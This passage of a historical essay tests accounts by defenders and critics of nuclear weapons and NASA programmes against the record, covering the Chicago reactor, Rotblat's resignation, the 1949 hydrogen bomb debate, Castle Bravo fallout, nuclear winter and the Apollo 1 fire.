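*The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short official history of the programme, describes how the committee supervising the research found out in November that Compton was already building at the stadium (under "A Brief Scare" in Atomic Archive's copy). He had told neither the committee nor Groves. Groves and a group of scientists including Oppenheimer then spent several days satisfying themselves that the experiment posed little danger.

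These accounts can be partly reconciled. Groves may have discussed the situation with Compton after learning of the decision, and remembered the conversation twenty years later as being about Compton's "suggestion". That version would spare him from saying that a subordinate had gone behind his back. But vanity doesn't explain everything in his account, since he also leaves out the days of checking, and mentioning them would have made him look more careful.

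The official history is probably right about the order of events, because it places them among dated decisions of that November and its author had no reputation to protect. But it isn't entirely independent, because Richard Hewlett, who reviewed the manuscript, had co-written the Atomic Energy Commission's own history of the same period. The committee's minutes would be a better check than the memories of those involved. Conant told Groueff in a 1965 interview that he didn't remember anything about another episode from 1942 and was amazed at what people were writing. The transcript is now at the Nuclear Museum.

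The reactor's place on the scale depends on whose position we consider. Compton and Fermi acted on the risk by fitting control rods, and accepted the remaining risk. Groves accepted it too, but if the official history is right, nobody had raised it with him when Compton made the decision, and he could examine it only because the committee found out in time. Nobody ever raised it with Hutchins, who was responsible for the campus, because Compton expected him to say no.

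## Reading defenders and critics of the arms race and nuclear testing

Compton could defend his silence by pointing to a reactor that had run safely. Veterans who argued about the arms race had no such result, because nobody knows what would have happened if the United States had built its bombs later or not at all. Defenders usually said their work was unavoidable, while those who regretted it usually said that somebody could have stopped. Each side has an interest in its own account, so a reader learns most from what each concedes to the other.

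### The belief in a German bomb

The scientists who began the race had reason to think they were behind Germany. Germany had started uranium research two years before the United States, as HistoryNet points out, and had quickly rebuilt a damaged plant in Norway that made heavy water, which some reactors need. Houghton writes in *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) that Americans believed the German project was significantly ahead of theirs.

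Otto Frisch wrote in his 1979 memoir that he hadn't kept quiet about the bomb because Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably had the same idea. The record supports him. In the spring of 1940, when he was a refugee physicist in Birmingham, he and Rudolf Peierls wrote a memorandum explaining how a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 could explode. They warned that Germany might already be developing the weapon and said the best reply would be the threat of a similar one.

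Frisch was wrong about the Germans, though. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, find that nobody in Germany worked out anything comparable, and conclude that a German bomb programme never started. They cite an estimate that the whole wartime uranium project cost 10 million marks. That was $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, a five-hundredth of what the Manhattan Project cost. Still, Frisch seems to have accurately described what he believed in 1940.

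Albert Einstein's regret is harder to reconcile with the documents, and he probably blamed himself for more than he had caused. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that he had made one great mistake, signing the letter to Roosevelt that recommended making atomic bombs, though the danger from Germany gave some justification. The letter, dated August 1939, warned that such bombs were conceivable. It asked Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists and help speed up their experiments, but did not recommend building a bomb. The essay *Are you really in a race?* also overstates the letter, listing it as a call to set up a Manhattan Project. According to Ord, the American effort then spent years under a badly run committee with little money, until the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain and told American scientists about British results.

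### When the Allies knew

Some early evidence that Germany was not racing appeared in its own scientific journals. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and Popp and colleagues argue that the leading physicists evidently had time for other work. Peierls and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reviewed recent papers for the British in August 1942 and did not sound alarmed. In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German article that suggested ignorance of a decisive point, but cautioned that the ignorance might be feigned.

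British intelligence had reached its conclusion by the summer of 1943. A 1994 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists reports that Michael Perrin, who advised British intelligence on nuclear matters, took Groves aside in 1943 and told him what it had concluded. Groves answered, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

Groves did try to find out. He took charge of atomic intelligence that summer and helped plan the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies into Europe to question scientists and seize their papers. Houghton describes how Groves and his colleagues disguised the mission as a survey of all enemy science so that the Germans would not guess its purpose. *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, reports that the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was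 unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was convinced within weeks. His biographer Stan Norris, in a comment under Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, adds that Groves tried to limit who heard the news so that the scientists would keep working.

The Federation of American Scientists, which is harsh on the bomb's defenders, makes Groves look less reasonable than he was. It quotes him saying that he had to assume a full German effort "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary," and presents this as his response to the papers Goudsmit found. The remark makes better sense as an explanation of his thinking before Alsos, because those papers were the kind of knowledge he meant.

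The leaders therefore did examine whether Germany was close to a bomb. In 1942 they could not rule it out, and even a small chance that Hitler alone would have one justified an expensive project as insurance. Calling that decision neglectful because the fear proved false would be outcome bias. There is much less evidence that anyone in charge asked whether the project should slow down or stop if the fear proved false. By 1944, Popp and colleagues write, the project had cost so much that stopping was out of the question, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose. The possibility that the race was mistaken belongs under "raised and set aside" as a reason to stop.

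*Are you really in a race?* suggests that nuclear weapons arrived perhaps a decade earlier because of the scientists. That may be right, but it depends on how much a peacetime Congress would have spent on a bomb, which no wartime document can settle.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, did stop working on the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, he says he left at the end of 1944 because the Germans had abandoned their project. Groves had already shocked him that March by remarking over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was sure that this was what Groves meant, though he did not remember the exact words with certainty.

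Norris checked this against Groves's appointment book and found that Groves visited Los Alamos twice that month, so the dinner could have taken place. Groves also testified in 1954 that, from about two weeks after taking charge, he had no doubt "that Russia was our enemy". That supports Rotblat's story, though not quite independently, since the testimony had been in print for three decades when Rotblat wrote. Groves also had a reason in 1954 to sound like an early anti-communist.

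As Norris pointed out, Rotblat stayed for another eight months after the dinner. In a 1998 interview quoted in reply to Norris, Rotblat said he had doubted since he arrived that the Germans could finish a bomb, and that he resigned when he learned they had given up. Although Groves's remark makes a better story, that news probably had more to do with Rotblat's leaving.

Another biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks that Rotblat was partly pushed out. According to Wellerstein's summary of the argument, French scientists on the project wanted to go home to their former chief, a known Communist, and Groves was alarmed that they might take secrets with them. James Chadwick, who headed the British team, could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British. Rotblat was still a Polish citizen and had refused to change nationality. In 1985 Rotblat warned readers that he had left out "extraneous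 personal elements" and that these were not necessarily unimportant.

Wartime papers could easily mislead a historian about why Rotblat left. He writes that the intelligence chief forbade him to discuss his reasons, so he and Chadwick agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. By his account, a document from December 1944 giving that reason would be repeating a cover story. But his wife really was trapped there, and if Brown is right, the cover story may have been partly true.

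The introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons. Rotblat said some of the others stayed to see whether the calculations were right, some because they hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He could not discuss the question with colleagues after he resigned, so he was relying on conversations from before then or long afterwards.

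### Warnings of a Soviet arms race

Rotblat also remembered Niels Bohr coming to his room to hear the BBC news, and sometimes staying to talk about the arms race he expected between East and West. There is better evidence of Bohr's warning. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged an early approach to the Soviet Union about controlling the weapon. In September the two leaders initialled a note that rejected telling the world about the project and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. They had heard his warning but set it aside at that point, treating it largely as a security problem.

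The prospect of an arms race came up again in 1945. Stimson told Truman in April that the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely, and his Interim Committee discussed what to tell the Russians. The Franck report, written by Chicago scientists in June, asked for a demonstration of the bomb and predicted that the Soviet Union could retrace American steps "within a few years". In July, Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein draft his letter, organised a petition that about seventy project scientists signed. It warned that if rival powers held these weapons without control, cities everywhere would be in "continuous danger of sudden annihilation". Groves held the petition until August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

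By the summer of 1945, Truman and Stimson had at least discussed a Soviet arms race and gone ahead, so it was a risk they accepted. They may have thought the Soviet Union would take longer to build a bomb than it did. According to Houghton, the later official consensus was that it could not have one before 1953. It tested one in August 1949, much as the Franck report had predicted.

In October 1947 Szilard wrote to the Attorney General that the deadlock with Russia did not surprise most of those who had worked on atomic energy during the war. Hindsight bias often produces such statements, but the petition confirms that he and dozens of others had seen the danger in advance. It isn't evidence that most of them had, and Rotblat remembered the majority as untroubled.

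### The hydrogen bomb in 1949

After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb. The committee's report of 30 October 1949 is the best document for checking later accounts of the debate. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but advised against the effort.

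Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex warning that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They were also alarmed that radioactivity from a few very large explosions might have global effects. They answered the objection that the Russians might build one anyway by arguing that an American programme would not deter the Russians, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a second annex, which called the weapon evil "in any light" and proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The members had plainly considered the Soviet threat, whether or not they judged it correctly.

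Bethe gave evidence to the committee. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he said he probably told its members that success was uncertain, and volunteered that the United States should not try. He also remembered a secret letter, about a page long, in which Conant told Oppenheimer that he would oppose the bomb whatever the others did. The interviewer, Martin Sherwin, had searched Conant's and Oppenheimer's papers but hadn't found the letter. When Sherwin asked for Conant's reasons, Bethe said he had "reconstructed" them. The annex that Conant signed is a safer source for his views, though it can't show that he held them before the meeting.

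Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed in January 1950. Bethe attacked the decision in print on moral grounds, then joined the project after Teller and Ulam found a workable design in 1951. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview (1993)*, he explained that once the design existed, either the United States or the Soviet Union could build the bomb, and he thought it better for the United States to do it first. When the interviewer, Richard Rhodes, recalled that Bethe had previously mentioned the Korean War as well, Bethe said he had just been about to bring it up.

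Bethe played down his role in the project. He joked to Rhodes that his main contribution had been to tell the engineers that an inch is 2.54 centimetres rather than 2.5, and said his work was not critical to success. Eleven years earlier, he had told Sherwin that he gave the main presentation of the new design at a meeting in Princeton in June 1951. Teller thought Oppenheimer and Rabi would take it better from Bethe. People who regret a weapon may well remember doing less to build it than they did.

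Bethe called Teller's memory "a very selective Swiss cheese". The best evidence for this concerns the 1954 hearing, where Teller testified against Oppenheimer. Teller later said he had made up his mind only minutes beforehand. But Bethe recalled that he and his wife had tried and failed to talk Teller out of it on an earlier evening, and Rhodes had found a document that recorded Teller saying, a week before he testified, that Oppenheimer had to be stopped. Bethe's other example is weaker, because people also forget papers for ordinary reasons. Teller had forgotten a paper on shock waves that the two wrote together in 1940, and Bethe suggested, laughing, that Teller forgot it because Bethe had worked on it.

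Herbert York was the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, which Teller had campaigned to create. In *The Advisors* (1976), he argued that the United States could safely have followed the committee's advice, because it would have had time to catch up if the Soviet Union had tested first. York had helped to build the weapons he was criticising, and he printed the committee's report at the back of the book so readers could judge his case. But his central claim is about something that never happened, and his agreement with Bethe is weaker evidence than it might be, because Bethe had read the book in manuscript.

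Teller's defenders said the Soviet Union would have built a hydrogen bomb regardless. Rhodes told Bethe that a proposal had reached Stalin in 1946 and that work had begun by 1948, before Truman gave his order. This undermines the Federation of American Scientists' claim that the Soviet Union built its bomb after hearing of Teller's. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapon and later became the country's best-known dissident, also said that a simple American offer for both sides to hold back would have failed. His concession is valuable because he had no reason to help Teller's case. But he was a young physicist in 1949 and was guessing about Stalin. Bethe thought Sakharov might have been wrong about the period after Stalin's death.

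Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, proposed a compromise in which the United States would build a hydrogen bomb without testing it, and announce that it would test only if another country did. Bethe thought this clever but wasn't sure it would have worked. He believed the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had stopped the plan.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The planners had expected a yield of 6 megatons (the force of 6 million tons of TNT), but the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the actual yield as 15 megatons.

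The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. Natural lithium has two main isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron it splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium fuses readily with deuterium. Well over half the lithium in Bravo was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. In fact, a fast enough neutron splits it too:

lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

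This produces extra tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fission supplied about two-thirds of the total energy and nearly all the dangerous fallout.

The distance at which a bomb's blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its yield, so an explosion two and a half times as powerful as expected increases that distance by about 36 per cent. The amount of radioactive material grows roughly in proportion to the energy from fission. A safety zone with a generous margin for blast could therefore be far too small for fallout.

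Physicists in 1954 had accelerators that could produce neutrons fast enough to reveal the lithium-7 reaction, so they could have discovered it before the test if they had thought to look. Even if none of the leaders understood lithium, they had reason to allow for a large error, because Mike, the first hydrogen device, had exceeded its predicted yield sixteen months earlier. They had discussed fallout and watched the winds, but the commanders went ahead after forecasters reported on the eve of the test that the winds had become less favourable. The leaders accepted the risk of fallout in general but came closer to neglecting the possibility of a yield this large.

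Radioactive ash reached the inhabited atolls within hours. The Americans evacuated 28 of their servicemen from Rongerik the next day, and the people of Rongelap and Utirik over the two days after that. Later estimates suggest that about 665 people on the islands were overexposed. The ash also fell on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* describes serious and lasting harm to health, and says Rongelap became uninhabitable.

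On 11 March the Atomic Energy Commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity" during a "routine atomic test". It said there were no burns and all were reported well. Burns from fallout can take about two weeks to appear, so this may have been true when the Commission wrote it. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, had less excuse when he told reporters on 31 March that the islanders seemed "well and happy", because by then many of the people from Rongelap had skin burns and were losing their hair.

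Strauss also said the *Lucky Dragon* must have been well inside the danger area. Later reconstructions put it outside the zone the Americans had declared, but the Nuclear Museum still describes it as inside the security zone. Strauss made these statements within a month of the test, when he was already defending a programme he wanted to continue.

### Strauss and Sakharov on fallout

Strauss published his memoir, *Men and Decisions*, in 1962, three years after the Senate refused to confirm him as secretary of commerce. Kirkus Reviews (1962) found him "determined to vindicate himself" and thought he had combed his diary notes for every point in his favour. He wrote those notes at the time of the events but chose later which ones to print.

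The record suggests that Strauss was consistent on the hydrogen bomb. In November 1949, as a member of the Commission, he wrote to Truman that the country must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The record on fallout is much less favorable to him. The reviewer says Strauss presents himself throughout as a humble, public-spirited servant of good causes. That image is worth comparing with his remarks of 31 March 1954, which are better checked against the doctors' reports than against his diary.

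Sakharov's memoirs contain more that is awkward for him. The Federation of American Scientists quotes him as saying that in the early years he and his colleagues "never questioned the vital importance of the work". He dated a change in his thinking to 1955, when a marshal's crude toast after the test of a bomb Sakharov had helped to design left him feeling as if he had been "lashed by a whip". He realised that the weapon's inventors would have no say over its use, though he admitted he had already known this in the abstract. The KGB repeatedly seized his manuscript and he had to rewrite parts of it, so he had rehearsed these scenes and may have improved them.

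A paper Sakharov published in 1958 confirms that he was already concerned about fallout at the time. He assumed that no dose of radiation is completely safe and that the chance of serious harm is proportional to the dose. Nuclear explosions create radioactive carbon, which stays in the air and in living things for thousands of years. He added up the small doses to everyone who would live in that time and estimated about 10,000 deaths for each megaton exploded. At that rate, a bomb of Bravo's size would eventually kill about 150,000 people, most of them not yet born.

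Teller wrote in the same year that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous to a person as being an ounce overweight. His claim can be roughly compatible with Sakharov's, though they seem to conflict, because Teller described the risk to one person and Sakharov the total deaths. Tests up to then had released about 50 megatons, which by Sakharov's figure meant 500,000 deaths. If 3 billion people were alive at any time over the next 8,000 years, and each lived for 50 years, about 480 billion people would share that risk. Each would have a chance of about one in a million of dying from the fallout.

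Sakharov's estimate assumes that even very small doses of radiation do harm in proportion to their size, which scientists still debate. His paper also suited his government, which had just suspended its own tests and was pressing the United States to do the same. But Sakharov lays out his assumptions and arithmetic clearly enough for a critic to check, which Strauss never did when he spoke to reporters about the islanders.

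### Smoke from burning cities

The leaders discussed here argued about blast, fallout, genocide and the ignition of the atmosphere. None of their accounts, and neither annex of the 1949 report, mentions that smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and cool the Earth. Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the possibility in 1982, after setting out to study what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues calculated that a large war could bring freezing temperatures to continental interiors in summer, an effect now known as nuclear winter.

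Most of the relevant evidence had been available for decades. Scientists knew that the eruption of Tambora in 1815 had preceded a year without a summer. Allied bombers had burned Hamburg and Tokyo, and in September 1950 smoke from Canadian forest fires darkened the midday sky over parts of the eastern United States. People planning nuclear attacks on hundreds of cities could have asked meteorologists where the smoke would go.

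One reason they didn't may be that they paid little attention to fire. Lynn Eden found in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that American war planners left fire damage out of their estimates for decades because they thought it too hard to predict. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences study did examine the climate after a nuclear war, but it considered dust rather than smoke and predicted little effect.

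Estimating the size of the effect required climate models that did not exist in 1949, and researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air. The leaders of the 1950s could not have calculated a nuclear winter, but they could have recognised that the question needed study, and in that sense they neglected it. Readers would not learn this from the memoirs of either defenders or critics, because nobody had mentioned the danger for them to remember.

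### Whether regret makes an account more accurate

People who regret their work are more willing to admit what they did and what they failed to ask. Sakharov's admission that he never questioned the work is more useful than anything a loyal memoir would have included on the subject. But regret can distort an account. Einstein exaggerated the importance of the letter he had signed, and Bethe played down his part in the hydrogen bomb. Rotblat's article presented his departure, which had several causes, as something closer to a single act of conscience.

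A speaker's regret is least useful for judging claims about what would otherwise have happened. A critic wants to believe that the weapon was avoidable, because if it wasn't, heeding his warnings would have made no difference. Strauss and Teller had an interest in believing that it was unavoidable. On this question, testimony from either side is weaker evidence than Sakharov's remark that restraint would have failed, or the documents showing when Soviet work began.

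The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitsa said he did not try to leave the atomic project for moral reasons, though admirers could easily have seen him as a Soviet Rotblat. In October and November 1945 he wrote to Stalin asking to leave, complaining about the overbearing manner of Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the project. He lost his posts and spent seven years under what amounted to house arrest. In the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, he told York that he had not acted for moral or political reasons, and that his country had to have the bomb because America did. A Soviet citizen talking to an American in Moscow had reason to be careful, but Kapitsa's 1945 letters support what he said.

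## Testing the claim that nobody foresaw the danger in Apollo and the Space Shuttle

The people who planned nuclear war never asked what smoke from burning cities would do to the climate, and nobody had put the question to them. After three astronauts died in a fire in 1967, NASA's leaders similarly said that nobody had seen the danger. Their claim is easier to check than the planners', because investigators quickly impounded the agency's papers and historians interviewed the people involved for decades. Whether it is true depends largely on what "the danger" means, because people at NASA had often discussed fire in a spacecraft but had paid far less attention to a fire on the ground.

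### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in an Apollo spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket at Cape Kennedy, rehearsing the countdown for a flight planned for the following month. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen. At 6.31 p.m. the crew reported a fire, which had probably started at a damaged wire near Grissom's couch. The hatch opened inwards, against the rising pressure, and took at least 90 seconds to remove. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report, and the fire ran out of oxygen after about 25 seconds. Rescuers took nearly five minutes to get the hatch off. By then all three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

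George Low took over the spacecraft programme that April. In a chapter reproduced in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, he listed three mistakes: the oxygen on the launch pad, too much flammable material in the cabin, and poor control of changes to the spacecraft. He admitted that "we had all been blind" to the oxygen problem, though this was hard to believe afterwards.

The problem was the pressure of the oxygen. Air at sea level has a pressure of 14.7 pounds per square inch (psi), and oxygen supplies only about 3 psi of that. In orbit, Apollo would carry pure oxygen at 5 psi. On the pad, the oxygen was at 16.7 psi, slightly above the pressure of the outside air, so each cubic foot of the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as ordinary air and more than three times as much as it would in flight. The cabin also had no nitrogen to absorb heat and slow the flames.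 Low explained that at 5 psi things burn much as they do in air, but that at 16 psi most nonmetallic materials burn explosively and even steel can catch fire.

### A precaution dropped in 1960

NASA couldn't use 5 psi on the ground, because the outside air would have pressed in on a cabin built to hold pressure in. It could have filled the cabin with air. Smithsonian magazine's *Apollo's Worst Day* traces the decision to use oxygen instead back to Mercury, the one-man capsule that came before Gemini and Apollo. NASA originally planned for the Mercury astronaut to breathe oxygen through his suit during ground rehearsals while air filled the cabin, as a precaution against fire. Then in 1960 a test pilot passed out because cabin air had leaked into his oxygen supply. The engineers couldn't stop the leak, so they filled the cabin with oxygen too.

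John Yardley, chief engineer of the Mercury capsule at its manufacturer, McDonnell, recalled that nobody was really worried about fire in such a small space. He had roughly calculated that a fire would burn itself out in a few seconds. If he remembered correctly, Mercury's engineers had considered a fire on the ground and accepted the risk to remove a hazard that had just knocked a man unconscious.

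Apollo's cabin had nearly six times the volume of Mercury's. At the pressures used on the pad, it held roughly 9 kilograms of oxygen, compared with less than 1.5 in Mercury. Yardley's argument was also flawed regardless of cabin size, because a fire can burn itself out quickly and still kill the crew, as the Apollo fire did.

North American Aviation, which built the Apollo spacecraft, noticed the difference in volume. Its engineers wanted a mixture of gases because of the greater risk of fire. NASA refused because a mixture would add weight and complexity, and could give astronauts the bends if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. Charles Frick, who then managed the spacecraft programme for NASA, ended a shouting match by telling his counterpart, "You are the contractor. You do as you're told."

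Managers at headquarters knew that a fire in flight would be terrible. They wrote in their contingency plan of July 1963 that fires in the spacecraft "must be precluded at all costs" and that even human skin could burst into flame in pure oxygen. If a fire broke out in space, astronauts were to seal their suits and empty the cabin of gas. Leaders accepted the risk that remained. Nobody seems to have asked whether the 1960 decision about the ground still made sense for a much larger spacecraft.

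### What people could have read

Several warnings about fire in pure oxygen were in print before Apollo 1. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of NASA's history of its launch site, describes a four-part survey of cabin atmospheres that Emmanuel Roth prepared for the agency in 1964. Roth warned that natural fabrics and most synthetics would burn violently in pure oxygen, and that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, wrote in an engineering journal that pure oxygen at 5 psi was a fire hazard, "especially great on the launching pad", and that nobody knew how to fight such a fire. Oxygen fires also broke out at an Air Force base and a Navy diving unit in 1965, and at a Californian company's plant in each of the three years before Apollo 1.

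Hendel came closest to predicting the accident. He named the right place, although in that sentence he was writing about 5 psi rather than the much more dangerous pressure used on the pad. An engineer who read him and knew the pad procedure could have made the connection. Historians looked for his article because the cabin had burned, and hindsight makes one sentence in one journal stand out more than it would have in 1964. But NASA had commissioned Roth's survey, so the agency can hardly say that the knowledge was unavailable.

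Some of the other warnings look prophetic only because of what happened. Ronald Newswald wrote in a 1966 review that the first casualty in space would probably occur on the ground, but he was discussing test chambers and hazards other than fire. Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at North American, told NASA about poor workmanship, dirty conditions and ignored procedures. NASA and the company interviewed him, the company dismissed him in early January, and his 57-page report reached a senior manager at the Cape the day before the fire. The company's head of quality control reportedly agreed that most of his complaints were true. American Spacecraft judges that none of the faults he reported was serious enough to cause a disaster, and that he was right to fear one "but not for any reason he could document". A warning is much better evidence of a neglected risk if it describes how the accident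 would happen.

NASA reserved the label "hazardous" for tests involving hazards such as fuelled rockets, explosives, high-pressure tanks or altitude chambers. The rehearsal involved none of these, so NASA did not label it hazardous, and the Senate committee blamed this for the lack of trained rescuers at the pad. The first firemen arrived almost nine minutes after the crew reported the fire. NASA has since classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous.

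### Hilliard Paige's letter to Joseph Shea

Joseph Shea succeeded Frick and managed the spacecraft programme until the fire. In early October 1966 he received a letter from Hilliard Paige, a vice president of General Electric, which NASA paid to watch for safety problems. Paige advised him not to be "unduly influenced" by Mercury and Gemini's success in using pure oxygen on the ground and in flight. He wrote, "The first fire in a spacecraft may well be fatal."

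Shea passed the letter to a deputy, Bill Bland, who took seven weeks to report back because of what he called "our usual press of more significant problems". Bland said a new study had found the fire hazard to be low. Shea sent Paige the study to show him "how secure we are", but added by hand that the problem was "sticky". He thought they had enough margin to keep a fire from starting, but wrote that "if one ever does, we do have problems."

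Smithsonian magazine quotes both sides of this exchange, including the postscript, but does not say where the letters are kept. The letters are much better evidence than the recollection Paige gave the historian Henry Lambright in 1991. Paige said that one of his engineers had set fire to some Velcro in oxygen to show him how fast it burned, and had told him that the warning "didn't seem to be registering" with NASA.

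Someone qualified had warned Shea, and he asked for a study. But NASA had tested samples of the cabin's Velcro and nylon netting only at 5 psi. After the accident, investigators found that they burned at least twice as fast at 16.7 psi. If Bland's study relied on the earlier tests, Shea could not have learned from it how a fire would behave on the pad. The letters are good reason to say that Shea was warned of the risk and set it aside, although a reader who gives him more credit for the study might say that he accepted the risk.

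### Shea's accounts in 1988 and 1998

Thirty-one years after the Apollo 1 fire, Shea told NASA's interviewer that "fire was always a concern" (Shea, 1998, *Oral History Transcript*). At the review before the spacecraft left the factory, Grissom had complained about the amount of Velcro. Shea got annoyed and said that without a spark there would be no fire unless the astronauts brought cigarettes. He then ordered the contractor to clean up the cabin and follow the fire rules.

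Shea placed the review "in like October", but the spacecraft had reached the Cape on 26 August, so the review must have been earlier. The mistake probably wasn't self-serving, because Shea blamed North American for responding slowly, and his date makes the company's delay look about two months shorter than it was.

The date was not the only part of Shea's explanation that changed. In 1988 he told the writer Charles Murray that the clean-up had to be finished by launch, "not at some arbitrary test point a month before". If that was the deadline, the contractor was not yet late when the fire happened. In 1998 he said the contractor's response arrived on the day of the fire, too late for anyone to do the work. The 1988 version fits the schedule better, because NASA had planned a walk-through of the cabin for 29 January, two days after the fire. It also suggests that Shea was not worried about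 a fire during the rehearsal, since he was willing to leave the flammable material in place for it.

Shea was bitter that he alone lost his job, which may help explain why he blamed North American more as time went on. NASA, by contrast, at first tended to blame the contractor but gradually admitted that the fire was largely its own management's failure, according to a 1969 *Fortune* article quoted in Apollo Explorer's *Source Notes*.

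### Who "we" were

Low included himself when he wrote that "we had all been blind", which made the statement more candid. But saying "all" also spread the blame so widely that nobody in particular had to answer for it, even though the people it covered knew different things.

| Who | What they knew about fire | What happened to the risk of a ground fire |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's engineers, 1960 | A fire on the ground was possible in a small cabin | Raised and accepted |
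| North American's engineers | Apollo's larger cabin made pure oxygen more dangerous | They objected to pure oxygen, but NASA overruled them |
| Joseph Shea, 1966 | Grissom's complaint about Velcro and Paige's letter | Raised in general terms and set aside |
| Astronauts | They had studied fires in flight | Not seriously considered |
| James Webb, head of NASA | No known warning about oxygen on the pad | Apparently never raised |

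Frank Borman, an astronaut who served on the accident board, told the Senate that he and his crewmate had thought hard about fire before their 1965 flight, because they would be the first Americans to take off their spacesuits in orbit. In testimony published by NASA, he said they had not considered the problem "sufficiently for test on the ground". When a senator suggested that this was negligence, he replied, "I guess you could call it negligence." The concession deserves some weight because he had more reason to defend the programme than to attack it. American Spacecraft's *Tragedy and Recovery* reports that he also told NASA's leaders he would not have been afraid to get into the spacecraft that day.

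It is harder to establish what Webb knew, partly because of a dispute about what his deputy, Robert Seamans, had told him. In 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed Apollo from headquarters, led a review that severely criticized North American's delays, costs and workmanship. After the fire, Webb claimed that nobody had told him about such problems. But in a 1999 interview published in The Space Review's *Capsule on fire*, Seamans said he met Webb every day and could not believe that he hadn't kept Webb informed of them.

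Senator Walter Mondale asked about the review at a hearing in February 1967. As Seamans remembered it, Phillips and his superior, George Mueller, both denied that there was a report, and Seamans then volunteered that Mondale might mean one of NASA's regular reviews of its contractors. In the car afterwards, Webb told him angrily that such remarks could lead to lawsuits worth millions. Seamans thought the review had taken place a month or two before the hearing, but Phillips had sent it to the company fourteen months before the hearing, so Seamans's memory is a poor guide to exactly when he told Webb anything. The review dealt with management rather than oxygen, so Webb could have read all of it without learning about the danger on the pad. But if Seamans was right about the lawsuits, NASA's witnesses had a reason to say less than they knew.

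Gene Kranz, a flight director in Houston, was much harder on himself. *Trial by Fire* (Mandel, 2019) quotes him telling his staff the Monday after the accident, "We are the cause!" He said that the simulators weren't working, that procedures changed daily, and that nobody had stood up and demanded a halt. But he did not mention oxygen, Velcro or the hatch, and his controllers had not designed the cabin. Someone trying to find out who neglected the fire risk would learn more from Shea's defensive interviews.

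### The risk figures that NASA is supposed to have suppressed

According to a popular story, Apollo's leaders stopped calculating the risks because the answers were too frightening. A probabilistic risk assessment works out the chance that a whole system will fail from the chances that its parts will. Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, writes that such an assessment gave Apollo less than a 5 per cent chance of success. NASA's administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm", and the agency gave up the method.

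Harry Jones, an engineer at a NASA research centre, was writing about fifty years after the events, and he does not name the administrator or say when the assessment took place. The quotation most likely comes from a 1989 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, who relied on interviews and gave no references. If so, the story is based on what someone told two journalists about twenty years after the events. It is plausible, but it will remain unconfirmed unless somebody finds the assessment or an order cancelling it.

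Shea remembered different numbers in an earlier *Oral History Transcript* (Shea, 1998), from that August. He said he had set a target of no more than one chance in a thousand of losing the astronauts, and about a 90 per cent chance of completing the mission. His team broke the mission into perhaps a hundred steps, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities together. The first results were a 30 per cent chance of success, which he called optimistic, and a little less than one chance in a hundred of losing the crew.

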